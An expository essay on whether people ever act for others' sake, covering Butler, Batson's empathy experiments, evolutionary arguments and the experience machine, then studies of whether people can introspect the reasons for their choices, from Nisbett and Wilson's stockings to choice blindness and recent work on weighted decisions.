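Psychological egoism is the view that every final end a person has is some benefit to herself. *Psychological Egoism* (May, 2011) gives the example of Pam, who saves Jim from a burning office building. An egoist can accept that Pam wanted Jim to live, but thinks she wanted it only as a means to some benefit to herself, perhaps being admired or not feeling terrible afterwards. Psychological hedonism is the narrower view that a person's only final ends are her own pleasure and freedom from pain. Two of Hume's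 chains of reasons ended there, though he thought people could also care about others for their own sake.

Egoism is easy to confuse with the truism that people act on their own desires. Pam's desire to save Jim was hers, but it was about Jim. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, made this point in sermons published in 1726. If we call every act selfish because it comes from the agent's own desire, we will need new words to distinguish a man who calculates his advantage from one who ruins himself to help a friend.

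The phrase "selfish gene" also causes confusion. Richard Dawkins used it in 1976 for genes that spread because of their effects, and genes have no motives. A gene that led parents to love their children for the children's own sake could spread very well. Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, points out that such parents would be altruists in the psychological sense but usually not in the biological one, because biologists call behaviour altruistic only if it lowers the organism's own fitness and raises another's. This definition doesn't require a mind, so even a plant could meet it.

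Disproving egoism also wouldn't prove that people are kind. Butler noticed that a man bent on revenge wants his enemy to suffer, which benefits neither of them. Doris, Stich and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, add the examples of wanting to preserve great art and wanting to do one's duty. If anyone wants any of these things for its own sake, egoism is false, even if nobody wants another person's well-being for its own sake.

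### Why doesn't swallowing a stone feel good?

Butler also argued against hedonism. He wrote that people enjoy eating food more than "swallowing a stone" because they have an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure depends on the appetite, so the appetite can't simply be a desire for the pleasure. Similarly, a Norwich City supporter is delighted when her team wins because she wanted it to win. Someone with no interest in football can't get the same delight by deciding he wants to feel it.

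This doesn't cover every pleasure, since a cool breeze can be pleasant even if you weren't hoping for one. But hedonism says that *all* final ends are pleasure or freedom from pain, so Butler needs only some cases to refute it.

The philosopher Elliott Sober (1992) replied that Butler's argument is about what people want, whereas hedonism is about why they want it. Suppose a woman's friends tell her that volunteering at a food bank made them happy, so she expects to enjoy it too. She enjoys her first evening there because she wanted to help and has helped, just as Butler says, but she wanted to help only because she expected to enjoy it.

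In *Butler's Stone*, Tilley (2018) looks for a way to rescue Butler's argument. The Scottish judge Lord Kames had tried to improve it in the eighteenth century by arguing that nobody can expect pleasure from a kind act until she wants to do it. Tilley thinks this is wrong, because a person might already expect pleasure if she trusts what someone has told her or notices that the act resembles others she has enjoyed. He concludes that Butler's argument doesn't refute hedonism but does undermine a popular reason for believing it, which is that we feel pleased when we get what we want, so pleasure must be what we were after. If Butler is right that some of this pleasure comes from getting what we wanted, that pleasure isn't evidence of why we wanted it.

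### Taking Elaine's place

Hobbes said he gave money to an old man because the sight of him was painful. But he could also have stopped the pain by crossing the street. The psychologist Daniel Batson realised that an experimenter could use this alternative to test explanations like Hobbes's. Batson's own view, the empathy-altruism hypothesis (Batson and Shaw 1991, *Evidence for Altruism*), is that feeling empathy for someone in need makes people want to help that person for her own sake. By empathy he means feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness, as distinct from feeling upset or alarmed oneself.

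Batson and colleagues published their best-known test in 1981. It involved 44 female students, and went like this:

1. Each student watched another student, Elaine, on what seemed to be closed-circuit television. Elaine was receiving electric shocks at random while she worked on a task. In fact the students were watching a recording of an actress.
2. Beforehand, the student had read a questionnaire about Elaine's values and interests. The researchers had made Elaine's answers either very similar to the student's own, to encourage empathy, or very different.
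3. After two trials Elaine was clearly suffering, and explained that a childhood accident had left her unusually sensitive to shocks. The experimenter asked whether the student would take her place.
4. Some students knew that if they refused, they could leave (easy escape). Others knew that they would have to watch eight more trials (difficult escape).

These are the shares who agreed to take the shocks:

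| | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy (Elaine was different) | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy (Elaine was similar) | 91% | 82% |

The students in the top row behaved as Hobbes's explanation predicts. Most helped if they would otherwise have to keep watching, and most left if they could. Nearly all of those in the bottom row helped in either case. Each group had only 11 students, so the gap between 82% and 91% is one student, but the gap between 18% and 91% is eight.

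In-Mind's *Altruism* reports more than half a dozen experiments that used the same logic, with consistent results. In one exception, from 1983, Batson's team told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", and even those who felt a lot of empathy tended to leave if it was easy. This suggests that their concern for the other person was fairly weak. It doesn't show that the concern was selfish, since people can care about someone and care more about avoiding pain.

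An egoist could object that leaving the room doesn't stop you thinking about Elaine. If your mother were in agony, you probably wouldn't expect to feel better by walking away. Students who felt empathy may have expected to stay upset if they left, and so helped for their own relief. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily people thought they could put the other person out of their minds. Those who felt empathy were more likely to help even when they expected to put the person out of their minds easily.

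### Guilt and praise

The students might also have worried about what others would think of them. In 1986 Jim Fultz, Batson and colleagues asked students to read notes from "Janet Arnold", a lonely first-year student who hoped to find a friend. They told some students to imagine how Janet felt and others to focus on how she got her message across. All of the students then unexpectedly got a chance to spend time with her.

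Half the students believed that nobody would find out if they refused. They returned their answers in sealed envelopes, and the researchers assured them that Janet wouldn't know anyone had asked them. The other half knew that both Janet and the experimenter would find out. The students who had imagined Janet's feelings offered her more time in both groups. If empathy worked by making people afraid of disapproval, it should have made a difference only in the second group.

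People can feel guilty about refusing to help even if no one else finds out. In a set of five studies published in 1988, Batson and colleagues gave some people an excuse not to help, for example by letting them see that most of those already asked had said no. The excuse sharply reduced helping among people who felt little empathy, but made much less difference among those who felt a lot.

Another of the five studies tested whether people help in order to feel good about themselves. Participants expected a chance to save someone from electric shocks, but some then learned that the person wouldn't be shocked after all. Anyone looking forward to being the rescuer should have been disappointed. But the people who felt the most empathy were as pleased when the danger went away on its own as when they removed it themselves.

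In the last study, people named the ink colour of various words. People tend to do this more slowly when a word relates to something on their minds. Among those encouraged to feel empathy, the people who helped were slower with words about the other person's need, such as "needy", but not with words such as "guilt" or "praise". This evidence is rather indirect, but it doesn't rely on people's own reports of their motives.

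Sealed envelopes can't rule out fear of divine punishment, because many people believe in a God who sees everything and wants them to help. Doris and colleagues note that nobody has systematically tested whether this fear could explain Batson's results. One way to test it would be to check whether the same pattern appears in people who don't believe in such a God.

Other explanations of why people help would count against egoism without supporting altruism. A student might help Elaine because she thinks she ought to, or because she wants to follow a norm for its own sake, as Gavrilets and Richerson's simulated people did. She might also help out of habit, without any ultimate goal. Batson said in 2011 that he knew of no clear evidence on whether people ever uphold a moral principle for its own sake.

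The link between empathy and helping seems to be real. William McAuliffe and colleagues found it again in 2018 in an online study of 680 people, far more than in the original studies. The explanation for the link is less certain.

### Do helpers confuse themselves with the other person?

Elaine's answers to the questionnaire resembled the student's own, which suggests another explanation. The psychologist Melvin Lerner wrote in 1980 that when we identify with a victim, we are really reacting to the thought of ourselves in that situation and are full of kindness "for our own sweet, innocent selves".

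Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested a version of this idea in 1997. They asked people how willing they would be to help a near-stranger or a close relative in need. To measure what they called oneness, they asked which of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles best represented the relationship, and how far people would use the word "we" for themselves and the other person. Once the researchers took oneness into account, empathy no longer predicted willingness to help. If helpers partly see the other person as themselves, they may not be acting for anyone else's sake.

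Batson's team replied the same year that these studies had several methodological flaws, and ran two experiments designed to avoid them. In the new experiments, empathy did lead people to help, and merging didn't explain why.

The circles may also fail to measure the kind of identity Cialdini's argument requires. "Identical" can mean very alike, as twins are, or the same person, as a woman of 30 is the same person as the woman of 70 she becomes. She is looking after herself if she saves for her old age, but she is looking after someone else if she pays her twin's rent, however alike they are. Only the second kind of identity would make helping selfish, and someone who chooses two overlapping circles to describe her relationship with her sister doesn't believe that she *is* her sister. As May has observed, if she did, we would naturally conclude that she was deluded. Doris and colleagues find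 no evidence in this research that people confuse themselves with others.

Cialdini's results could still show that closeness, rather than empathy, moves people to help. That would be a problem for Batson's theory, but it would give little support to egoism. A mother may want her son to be well for his own sake because she feels so close to him.

### Which kind of parent would selection favour?

Sober rejected Butler's argument but didn't accept hedonism. In *Unto Others* (1998), he and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued that natural selection is unlikely to have made people pure egoists. They used parental care as an example, because children need years of care and parents who neglect them may never have grandchildren. Selection could have led parents to provide this care by making them want their children to do well for its own sake. Or it could have made them want only their own pleasure,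 and feel good when their children thrive and bad when they don't. A third possibility is that parents want both their children's welfare and their own pleasure for their own sake.

Sober and Wilson saw no reason to think that direct concern for a child's welfare would have been harder for selection to produce than hedonism, or would have used more energy. But they thought it would be more reliable. A parent who cares only about her own pleasure and pain helps only if believing that her child is in trouble causes her pain, and occasionally it might not. The pain must also be strong enough, and she must get more pleasure from her children's welfare than from ice cream or a head massage.

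Stich finds these two arguments weak. He says fear works in much the same way. The belief that a bear is nearby causes an unpleasant feeling, which helps make a person run. People could in principle have evolved a direct desire to take precautions instead, but they evolved fear, even though it is imperfect. The arguments also don't apply to a parent who helps because she expects to feel bad *later* if she doesn't, since she needn't be in pain now.

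Sober and Wilson's better argument concerns the hedonistic parent's beliefs. She helps her child because she thinks helping is the best way to feel better. Ordinary beliefs change with the evidence, so she might discover that a few glasses of wine work faster, which would give her a reason to stop helping. An altruistic parent also has to work out how to help, but she isn't helping in order to feel better, so learning that wine would cheer her up gives her no reason to stop.

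Stich replies that the belief need not be an ordinary one, because some states that guide behaviour seem to be largely cut off from the rest of what a person knows. In a familiar visual illusion, for example, two lines still look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal. If selection had fixed the link between helping and feeling better in a similar way, drinking wine would not weaken it, and the hedonistic parent could be just as reliable as the altruistic one.

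This reply keeps hedonism possible, but it is no longer obvious what it means to say that a mother is really pursuing pleasure if she would go on helping her child whatever she learned about her own pleasure. She behaves exactly as if she wanted her child to be well for its own sake. Stich accepts that Sober and Wilson's argument raises deep questions about what the two sides are claiming.

Selection would also have had to work with the motives animals already had. Animals were presumably seeking pleasant things and avoiding painful ones long before any could think about what their young needed. Adding a new source of pleasure may have been easier than adding a new kind of final end, even if a new final end would have had advantages. So evolutionary reasoning makes direct concern for children quite plausible but can't show that parents have it.

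The brain's reward signals help to produce concern for others, but that does little to show that the concern is selfish. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that 18-month-old children will leave a new toy and cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped. Past praise from their parents may explain how the children came to want to help, but it doesn't follow that they now help in order to get praise. When Warneken and Tomasello rewarded 20-month-olds for helping, the children later helped less.

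### Would you plug in?

Another way to test whether people want only pleasure is to imagine offering them as much as they like. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you wanted. You could feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend, without knowing that you were floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick thought most people would refuse to use the machine, because they want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them.

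Philosophers mostly use the machine to argue about what makes a life go well, but people's answers are also evidence about what they want. When Dan Weijers put the question to students in a study published in 2014, 84% said it would be best not to connect. A hedonist can explain some of these answers, since the students may have distrusted the machine, found the tank disgusting, or been reluctant to give up the life they had.

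Felipe De Brigard tested the last of these possibilities in 2010 by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in the machine all along because of a mistake, and that they could now either stay or return to their real lives. Among students told nothing about those lives, 46% chose to stay. Among those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87% did, and among those told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, 50% did.

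If the students had cared above all about living in the real world, far more of them should have left. Attachment to the life they know therefore probably explains much of people's usual refusal to plug in, which makes that refusal weaker evidence against hedonism than Nozick supposed. But the Monaco group's choices are also hard for hedonists to explain, because half the group turned down what sounds like a very pleasant life. They may have doubted that it would be pleasant, or they may have wanted to stay with the family and friends they thought they had, which isn't obviously a desire for pleasure.

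These are also only answers about an imagined situation. About one student in eight said they would rather go to prison than live in a simulation, but they didn't have to act on that choice.

We can learn little about egoism in general from the experience machine, because someone who refuses it in order to write a real novel, and to be famous for it, may be entirely selfish. A choice that distinguishes her from an altruist has to involve another person. Suppose a father must choose between two futures. In one, his daughter is well, but he believes for the rest of his life that she is dying. In the other, she is dying and he believes she is well. Either way, he will forget having made the choice.

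Many fathers would surely choose the first option, which seems to count heavily against hedonism. A hedonist could reply that a father chooses it because he can't bear the few seconds between condemning his daughter and forgetting it. But then he accepts decades of misery to avoid a few seconds of it, which is a strange choice for someone who wants only to feel good.

### The egoism that no experiment could test

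The evidence is strongest against versions of egoism that specify what the helper gains. People who feel empathy don't seem to help only to escape an unpleasant sight, avoid disapproval or enjoy being the rescuer. Most participants in these studies were students, the groups were often small and the stakes were usually low, so we can't use the results to estimate how often people act for someone else's sake. But egoism is a claim about every act, so a few clear exceptions would refute it.

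In an argument that John Brunero later examined, Sober and Wilson doubted that experiments could settle whether every goal is selfish, because an egoist can explain any result by supposing some further internal reward. Batson answered that his experiments had already ruled out the egoistic explanations they offered. He is right that a new explanation deserves attention only if somebody can say what it is, but an egoist can still insist that there must be one.

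At the extreme, he could say that Pam ran into the fire for an unconscious satisfaction that always accompanies helping, always outweighs the danger, and has no detectable effects of its own. No experiment could count against this claim, because it predicts exactly what altruism predicts, but it also gives nobody a reason to believe it. The suspicion that Pam wanted to impress her colleagues is different, even if she was unaware of wanting to, because it implies that she would have been less likely to go in if nobody could have found out.

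## Do people know why they made a choice?

Pam may sincerely say she ran into the fire for Jim's sake, but she could be wrong about why she did it. People can also be wrong about why they failed to help. Bibb Latané and John Darley found that the larger the group that overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure in another room, the less likely any one member was to go and help. They asked participants "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly" whether the presence of other people had influenced them, and participants kept saying it hadn't.

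These participants may have been unwilling to admit it, since nobody likes to think that they left a stranger to suffer because others were around. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) therefore looked mostly at choices that nobody would be ashamed of. They concluded that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices and judgements. On their account, someone who explains a choice is working out a plausible reason for it, much as a stranger would.

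### Four identical pairs of stockings

In their best-known study, presented as a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought they had misunderstood the question or were "dealing with a madman".

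The researchers found this effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. They weren't sure what caused it, but suggested that shoppers may habitually look at everything before choosing, which would favour whatever they see last.

They found similar mistakes in other tasks. In one, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later had to name a detergent. One pair, "ocean" and "moon", hinted at Tide. On average, pairs like this doubled the rate at which students gave the hinted answer, from 10% to 20%. The students hardly ever mentioned the word pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

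People also credited things that had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment from 1931 in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them later mentioned his hint. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which did not help anyone solve the problem. All of them said the twirling had helped and the swinging cord hadn't.

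The stocking study shows that something can influence a choice without the chooser knowing it, but not that the reasons people gave were false. Nisbett and Wilson admit that people may often have been right that something else mattered more than the factor under study, and that some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

Nisbett and Wilson doubted only that a person can observe how she came to prefer something, which is a narrower conclusion than readers sometimes assume. They accepted that she knows her own sensations, emotions, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. A shopper, for example, knows that she prefers the pair on the right and that she is bored with the survey.

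### Could a stranger have guessed?

If people explain their choices by working out what is plausible, strangers should be able to give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by giving female students a long file about a woman who had applied to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five details, such as whether she was attractive, whether she had excellent academic results and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The students made four judgements about her and said how each detail had affected each one. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect their own judgements.

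| Judgement | Correlation between students' reports and real effects | Correlation between students' reports and strangers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The students were very accurate about intelligence, but so were the strangers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the real effects. Everyone knows that good academic results make a person seem intelligent. Students and strangers were wrong about the other three judgements in much the same ways. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a correct report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

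This is a good test, but the experiment applied it to group averages. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the students like the woman more and half like her less, and every student knew which way it had affected them. The average effect and the average report would both be about zero, so the results would not show the students' self-knowledge. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) objected that Nisbett and his colleagues had used inappropriate statistical tests in several studies. They reanalysed the data from this experiment and found clear evidence that the students had some access to their mental processes.

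Smith and Miller also argued that nothing could count against the theory as Nisbett and Wilson had stated it. Wrong answers supported it, and right answers could be put down to a lucky choice of explanation. They also argued that its definition of a cause left people no way to know the causes of what they did. With the stockings, for example, the effect of position shows up only when you compare the choices of many shoppers. Each shopper made one choice and couldn't observe what she would have chosen if the pairs had been in a different order.

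That is a fair defence of shoppers who failed to mention position. But they also couldn't observe what they would have chosen if one pair had been less sheer, and they still named features like sheerness as their reason.

*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025), a more recent defence of introspection, argues that researchers have drawn sceptical conclusions from the stocking study because they expected introspection to reveal what caused the decision process, when its proper target is the process itself. It also argues that they confused introspection with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it. On this view, a shopper might be fully aware of comparing one pair with the next, even if she had no idea that their order was affecting the result.

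This defends introspection by narrowing what it is supposed to reveal. Someone who asks the shopper why she chose that pair usually wants to know what caused her to choose it over the others. If introspection was never supposed to reveal that, she will need to find out some other way, and so will anyone who hopes to trace a goal back to a drive through introspection.

### Defending the wrong face

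The stocking study could only show that the shoppers as a group had overlooked something. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify individuals whose explanations couldn't be true.

An experimenter showed each participant 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces, and she pointed to the face in each pair that she found more attractive. For some pairs, he then turned both photographs face down, slid one across the table and asked her to pick it up and explain her choice. In three rounds, he used a hidden card to give her the face she had rejected.

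The 118 people in the analysis noticed only 46 of 354 switches, or 13%, at the time. Johansson and colleagues revealed the trick at the end of a later interview, and participants who then said they had noticed something could pick out the photographs they suspected. Even if every possible detection counts, participants caught no more than 26% of the switches. They did no better when the two faces looked quite different. In a smaller study with male faces, eye-tracking confirmed that people looked at the pictures both before and after choosing.

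Before revealing the trick, the researchers described it as a hypothetical experiment to participants who had shown no suspicion. Of the participants who had missed every switch, 84% thought they would have noticed a switch in such an experiment.

When participants explained choices they hadn't made, some gave reasons that fitted only the face they hadn't chosen. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman might say they picked the woman in the picture for her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as praising a smile while holding a picture of someone solemn. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a switch found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices.

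People make the same mistake with other things. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall and colleagues, 2010), researchers secretly switched samples of jam and tea, and people noticed no more than a third of the switches. They missed at least half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013) reports that many participants still miss such switches when researchers control for attention and engagement. People can also make the opposite mistake. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people confidently rejected an outcome they wanted if they had reached it through an incorrect action.

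Johansson and colleagues' evidence isn't enough to support a radical reading they mention, that confabulation is normal and truthful explanations are what need defending. Even if false explanations sound like true ones, that doesn't show how common the false ones are. The mistake may also begin with memory. A participant may have known exactly why she preferred the first face, then forgotten what it looked like during the two seconds it was out of sight.

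### How hard should researchers look?

Some psychologists think that experiments like these underestimate what people know, because researchers don't ask in the right way. In 1994, David Shanks and Mark St. John argued that researchers should use the most sensitive test of awareness available before concluding that someone is unaware of something. In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks questioned the common belief that unconscious influences often bias our decisions, and argued that many of the supporting studies had tested awareness poorly. Shanks's team also failed to replicate the results of the experiments on romantic thoughts and spending.

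Johansson and colleagues agree that they would have recorded more detections by asking about a switch in every round. They have no doubt that most people who knew to look for the switches would have spotted them immediately. But they wanted to imitate ordinary choices, in which people have no reason to be suspicious. They therefore measured what people notice without prompting, not the most they could notice.

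Nisbett and Wilson did ask the shoppers directly whether position had influenced them, but the shoppers may have taken this to mean "Was position one of your reasons?" They could truthfully answer no to that, because they didn't think stockings were better for being on the right.

### The shovel and the chicken shed

Some striking false explanations come from people whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain to control severe epilepsy. In these patients, each half of the brain sees only what appears on the opposite side of the visual field, and usually only the left half can speak. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient, P.S., two pictures at once. The left half saw a chicken's claw and the right half saw a snowy scene.

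P.S. then had to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand, which the left half of the brain controls, pointed to a chicken. His left hand pointed to a shovel, which is useful for clearing snow. When the researchers asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that was speaking had never seen the snow. He didn't know why he had pointed to the shovel, but he gave his explanation without hesitating.

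Gazzaniga concluded that the left half of the brain contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of whatever the person does, and he thought that everyone has one. The experiment shows that someone can fluently explain an action even when the part of the brain giving the explanation has no information about the action's cause. But the information was missing because of an operation that hardly anyone has had. In most people, the speaking half of the brain would have received the information about the snow, and the explanation might well have been correct.

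### A hundred homes

None of these experiments measured how accurate people are about an ordinary choice with ordinary reasons. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, whose five main studies included 1,144 people in the United States. In the first study, participants made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants said how much they had cared about each attribute, and the researchers compared these answers with the weights that best explained their choices.

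A smaller example shows how the comparison works. Suppose there are only four attributes, and a woman gives size a weight of 0.8, the kitchen 0.2, traffic −0.6 and the garden 0. The minus sign means that she prefers less traffic. She values each home like this:

value = 0.8 × size + 0.2 × kitchen − 0.6 × traffic

Let each attribute run from 0 to 1. A large home (0.9) with a poor kitchen (0.2) on a busy road (0.8) is worth 0.28 to her. A smaller home (0.5) with a good kitchen (0.9) on a quiet street (0.2) is worth 0.46, so she will usually choose that one. The researchers see only her choices, and they work backwards to find the weights. Suppose they recover hers exactly, and then ask her and an observer what they think the weights were:

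| Attribute | Weight fitted to her choices | Weight she reports | Weight the observer guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Kitchen | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Traffic | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Garden | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

To get the correlation, subtract each column's average from the numbers in it, and then calculate:

r = sum of (fitted × reported) ÷ √(sum of fitted² × sum of reported²)

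This gives 0.72 ÷ √(1.00 × 0.56), or 0.96, for the woman and 0.48 ÷ √(1.00 × 0.52), or 0.67, for the observer. The observer could tell that she avoided traffic but wrongly thought she cared most about the kitchen.

Morris and colleagues repeated the study with a fresh set of homes for each person, and again with real films. To make the choices between films matter, they had people watch the trailer for one of the films they had picked. These were the results for people who made the choices:

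| Choices | People | Average correlation | Average without people who used one attribute | Described their method correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 237 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 35% |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | 251 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Films | 235 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 47% |

The fourth column matters because about half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute. Someone who looked only at size could score a perfect 1 just by saying so. The averages fall only slightly without these people, so these easy cases don't explain the result.

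The last column is about how people combined the attributes. Only 40% weighed them as the woman in the example did. The others took shortcuts, such as giving equal weight to everything they cared about, or noting which home was better on each attribute but not by how much. There were six possible methods, so someone guessing which one they had used would have been right about 17% of the time. People did better than that, but they knew what they had cared about much better than they knew how they had combined the attributes.

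Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44, much lower than the actual result. Only three predicted a figure as high as 0.80, and senior faculty gave the lowest predictions, averaging 0.32. But the experts predicted almost exactly how many people would describe their method correctly.

### What the observers missed

Morris and colleagues also used a tougher version of Nisbett and Wilson's test. The strangers in 1977 had only a summary of the details, but this time each observer saw all 100 pairs that one of the choosers had seen and which option that person chose each time. The observers, unlike the choosers, also earned more money for more accurate guesses. Even so, their average correlation was lower than the choosers', by 0.17 for homes (about 0.63) and by 0.25 for films (about 0.32).

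The choosers therefore knew something that the observers couldn't work out from the choices. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most plausible explanation, though they don't claim to have proved it. Choosers might instead have guessed from their own histories, as someone who lives in Manhattan could guess that she will put up with a small home in a good location. But observers with backgrounds like the chooser's did no better than other observers, and people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about their own choices.

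Nisbett and Wilson themselves discussed whether people know how much weight they give to different pieces of information. That makes it hard to defend them by saying that how much you care about size is a preference, and that they never denied people know their preferences. Earlier studies had found that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could report their weights with some accuracy, and Nisbett and Wilson suggested that these people were only remembering the rules from their training. That explanation is much less convincing for someone choosing a home, since few people are trained to weigh a kitchen against traffic.

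The task made self-knowledge easier in some ways. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report it. They also listed every attribute in a table. When someone visits a real flat, a smell of damp that she barely notices may put her off, or a friendly landlord may win her over, and neither would appear on her list of reasons.

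The study also couldn't have found a position effect like the one with the stockings. The researchers asked only about the listed attributes, and they reasonably excluded anyone who chose the option on the same side more than 80% of the time, since such people may just have been clicking through. A person could therefore report her weights perfectly and still slightly prefer the home on the right without knowing it.

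Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues gave people questionnaires about how much insight they had into themselves, but the answers didn't predict who would be accurate. People who feel they know their own minds may be no better at explaining their choices than people who don't.

### More than one motive

The shoppers who overlooked position and the people who accurately reported what they wanted in a home may be less different than they seem. Hubacher Haerle argues in *On Self-Knowledge of Motives* that sceptics have relied on "the myth of the one true motive", the assumption that every action has a single real cause. If several things can cause a choice together, a shopper could overlook the effect of position and still be right about another cause. Her other reasons would have to be false only if position was the sole cause.

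He borrows an example from Anscombe, in which someone signs a petition partly because he admires the person promoting it. The signer may have other motives too, and may not think his admiration is a good reason to sign. He still knows one of his motives if he is right that admiration influenced him and hasn't just made a lucky guess.

Hubacher Haerle suggests two ways in which a shopper could be right to say that she chose a pair because it looked the nicest. Its appearance and its position might both have contributed. Or its position might have made it look nicer, which then led her to choose it. In the second case she has named a real cause and left out only what produced it. We don't usually expect people to go further back than that. For example, a man can explain that he ordered soup because he was cold without also explaining why he was cold.

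This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the stocking study proved the shoppers wrong, but it shows only that their reasons *could* have been true. A shopper might equally have picked the last pair out of habit and then looked for a reason. One way to find out would be to ask some people which pair looked the sheerest before telling them they would have to judge quality. If they favoured the pair on the right, position was probably affecting how the stockings looked.

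Knowing a motive also takes more than correctly naming it. Suppose a shopper says she chose stockings "because they're sheer" only because that is what people say about stockings. Even if sheerness did influence her, her answer was right by luck. The argument from several motives can't rule this out, but Morris and colleagues provide some evidence against it. They found that people's reports often follow what influenced them, at least when the considerations are in plain view. Neither argument yet covers motives that last for years, which may be harder to see than a preference for large homes.

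Hubacher Haerle accepts that his argument doesn't cover choice blindness, where he thinks the stated motive and the real cause must be completely separate. He concedes more than he needs to. Suppose a participant chose one of two photographs because the woman in it had a nice smile, then received the other photograph and praised the smile in that one. The participant was wrong about which face they had chosen, but may have been right that they were looking for a nice smile. A stated reason has to be false only if it fits the new face and not the original one.

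He responds differently to those false reasons, arguing that the experiment is too deceptive to tell us much about ordinary life. He is right that nobody should use it to estimate how often people get their motives wrong. But the experimenters supplied only the wrong photograph, and the participants came up with the false reasons themselves. Outside the laboratory, people can make a similar mistake without being tricked, because what they value changes over time. If Kate explains at 45 why she chose surgery as a teenager, she may describe what she loves about it now and sincerely believe that she loved it then.

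He also says in a footnote that his argument applies to Gazzaniga's studies, but it is hard to see how it could apply to the shovel. P.S. pointed to it with a hand controlled by the other half of his brain, which had seen snow. Cleaning out a chicken shed was almost certainly not one of several motives for pointing to it. The reply about unusual circumstances is much stronger here, since the two halves of most people's brains are connected.

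Hubacher Haerle considers whether a motive must be a relevant cause of a choice, and not just any cause, for knowing about it to count as self-knowledge, but isn't convinced that it must. This requirement would make a big difference for the runner. Suppose concern for her health gets her out of bed one morning in twenty, and the wish for a quiet half hour does so on the other nineteen. She is right that she runs for her health, but anyone who relied on her answer to predict what she will do would usually be wrong. She might learn more by seeing whether she still goes running in a week when her daughter is away and the house is quiet all day.

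## Can people discover their deeper motives by looking inward?

The people who chose between homes knew fairly well what they had cared about, but each choice was quick and a table listed everything they had to consider. A motive that lasts for years is harder to observe. A student who spends ten years becoming a surgeon may want to master something difficult, to have power over life and death, or to belong to a close team. Since the 1950s, some psychologists have believed that people can't reliably identify such motives by introspection, and have looked for them in the stories people make up.

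### Stories about pictures

In the Picture Story Exercise, a person looks at a few pictures of everyday scenes and writes an imaginative story about each. Trained coders count certain kinds of imagery in the stories, usually to measure the needs for achievement, affiliation and power. Schultheiss and Koellner (2021) describe people with a strong need for achievement as getting "a kick out of" doing something well. Those with a strong need for affiliation enjoy close, harmonious contact with others, and those with a strong need for power enjoy having an impact on people or dominating them.

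Suppose the picture shows two women in a laboratory. If the student writes that the women have worked on a vaccine for years and are desperate to get it right, the story counts towards achievement. If she writes that they are old friends making up after a quarrel, it counts towards affiliation. If she writes that the older woman is bullying the younger one into faking a result, it counts towards power.

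According to the Human Motivation & Affective Neuroscience Lab's *Assessment of implicit motives*, researchers decided which imagery to count by arousing a need in one group but not in another and comparing the groups' stories. In the early work on achievement, for example, some students wrote their stories after taking tests that supposedly measured their intelligence, while others wrote in a relaxed setting. These experiments show that a temporary state can change people's stories. To show that the stories also reveal lasting motives, researchers had to look at what the writers did later.

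McClelland, Koestner and Weinberger (1989), in *How do self-attributed and implicit motives differ?*, argued that stories and questionnaires measure two kinds of motive. Implicit motives, which appear in the stories, grow out of things people enjoyed before they could talk. Self-attributed motives, which people report on questionnaires, come from what their parents taught them and how they see themselves. On this theory, stories should predict what people do spontaneously over long periods, and questionnaires should predict what they choose when asked.

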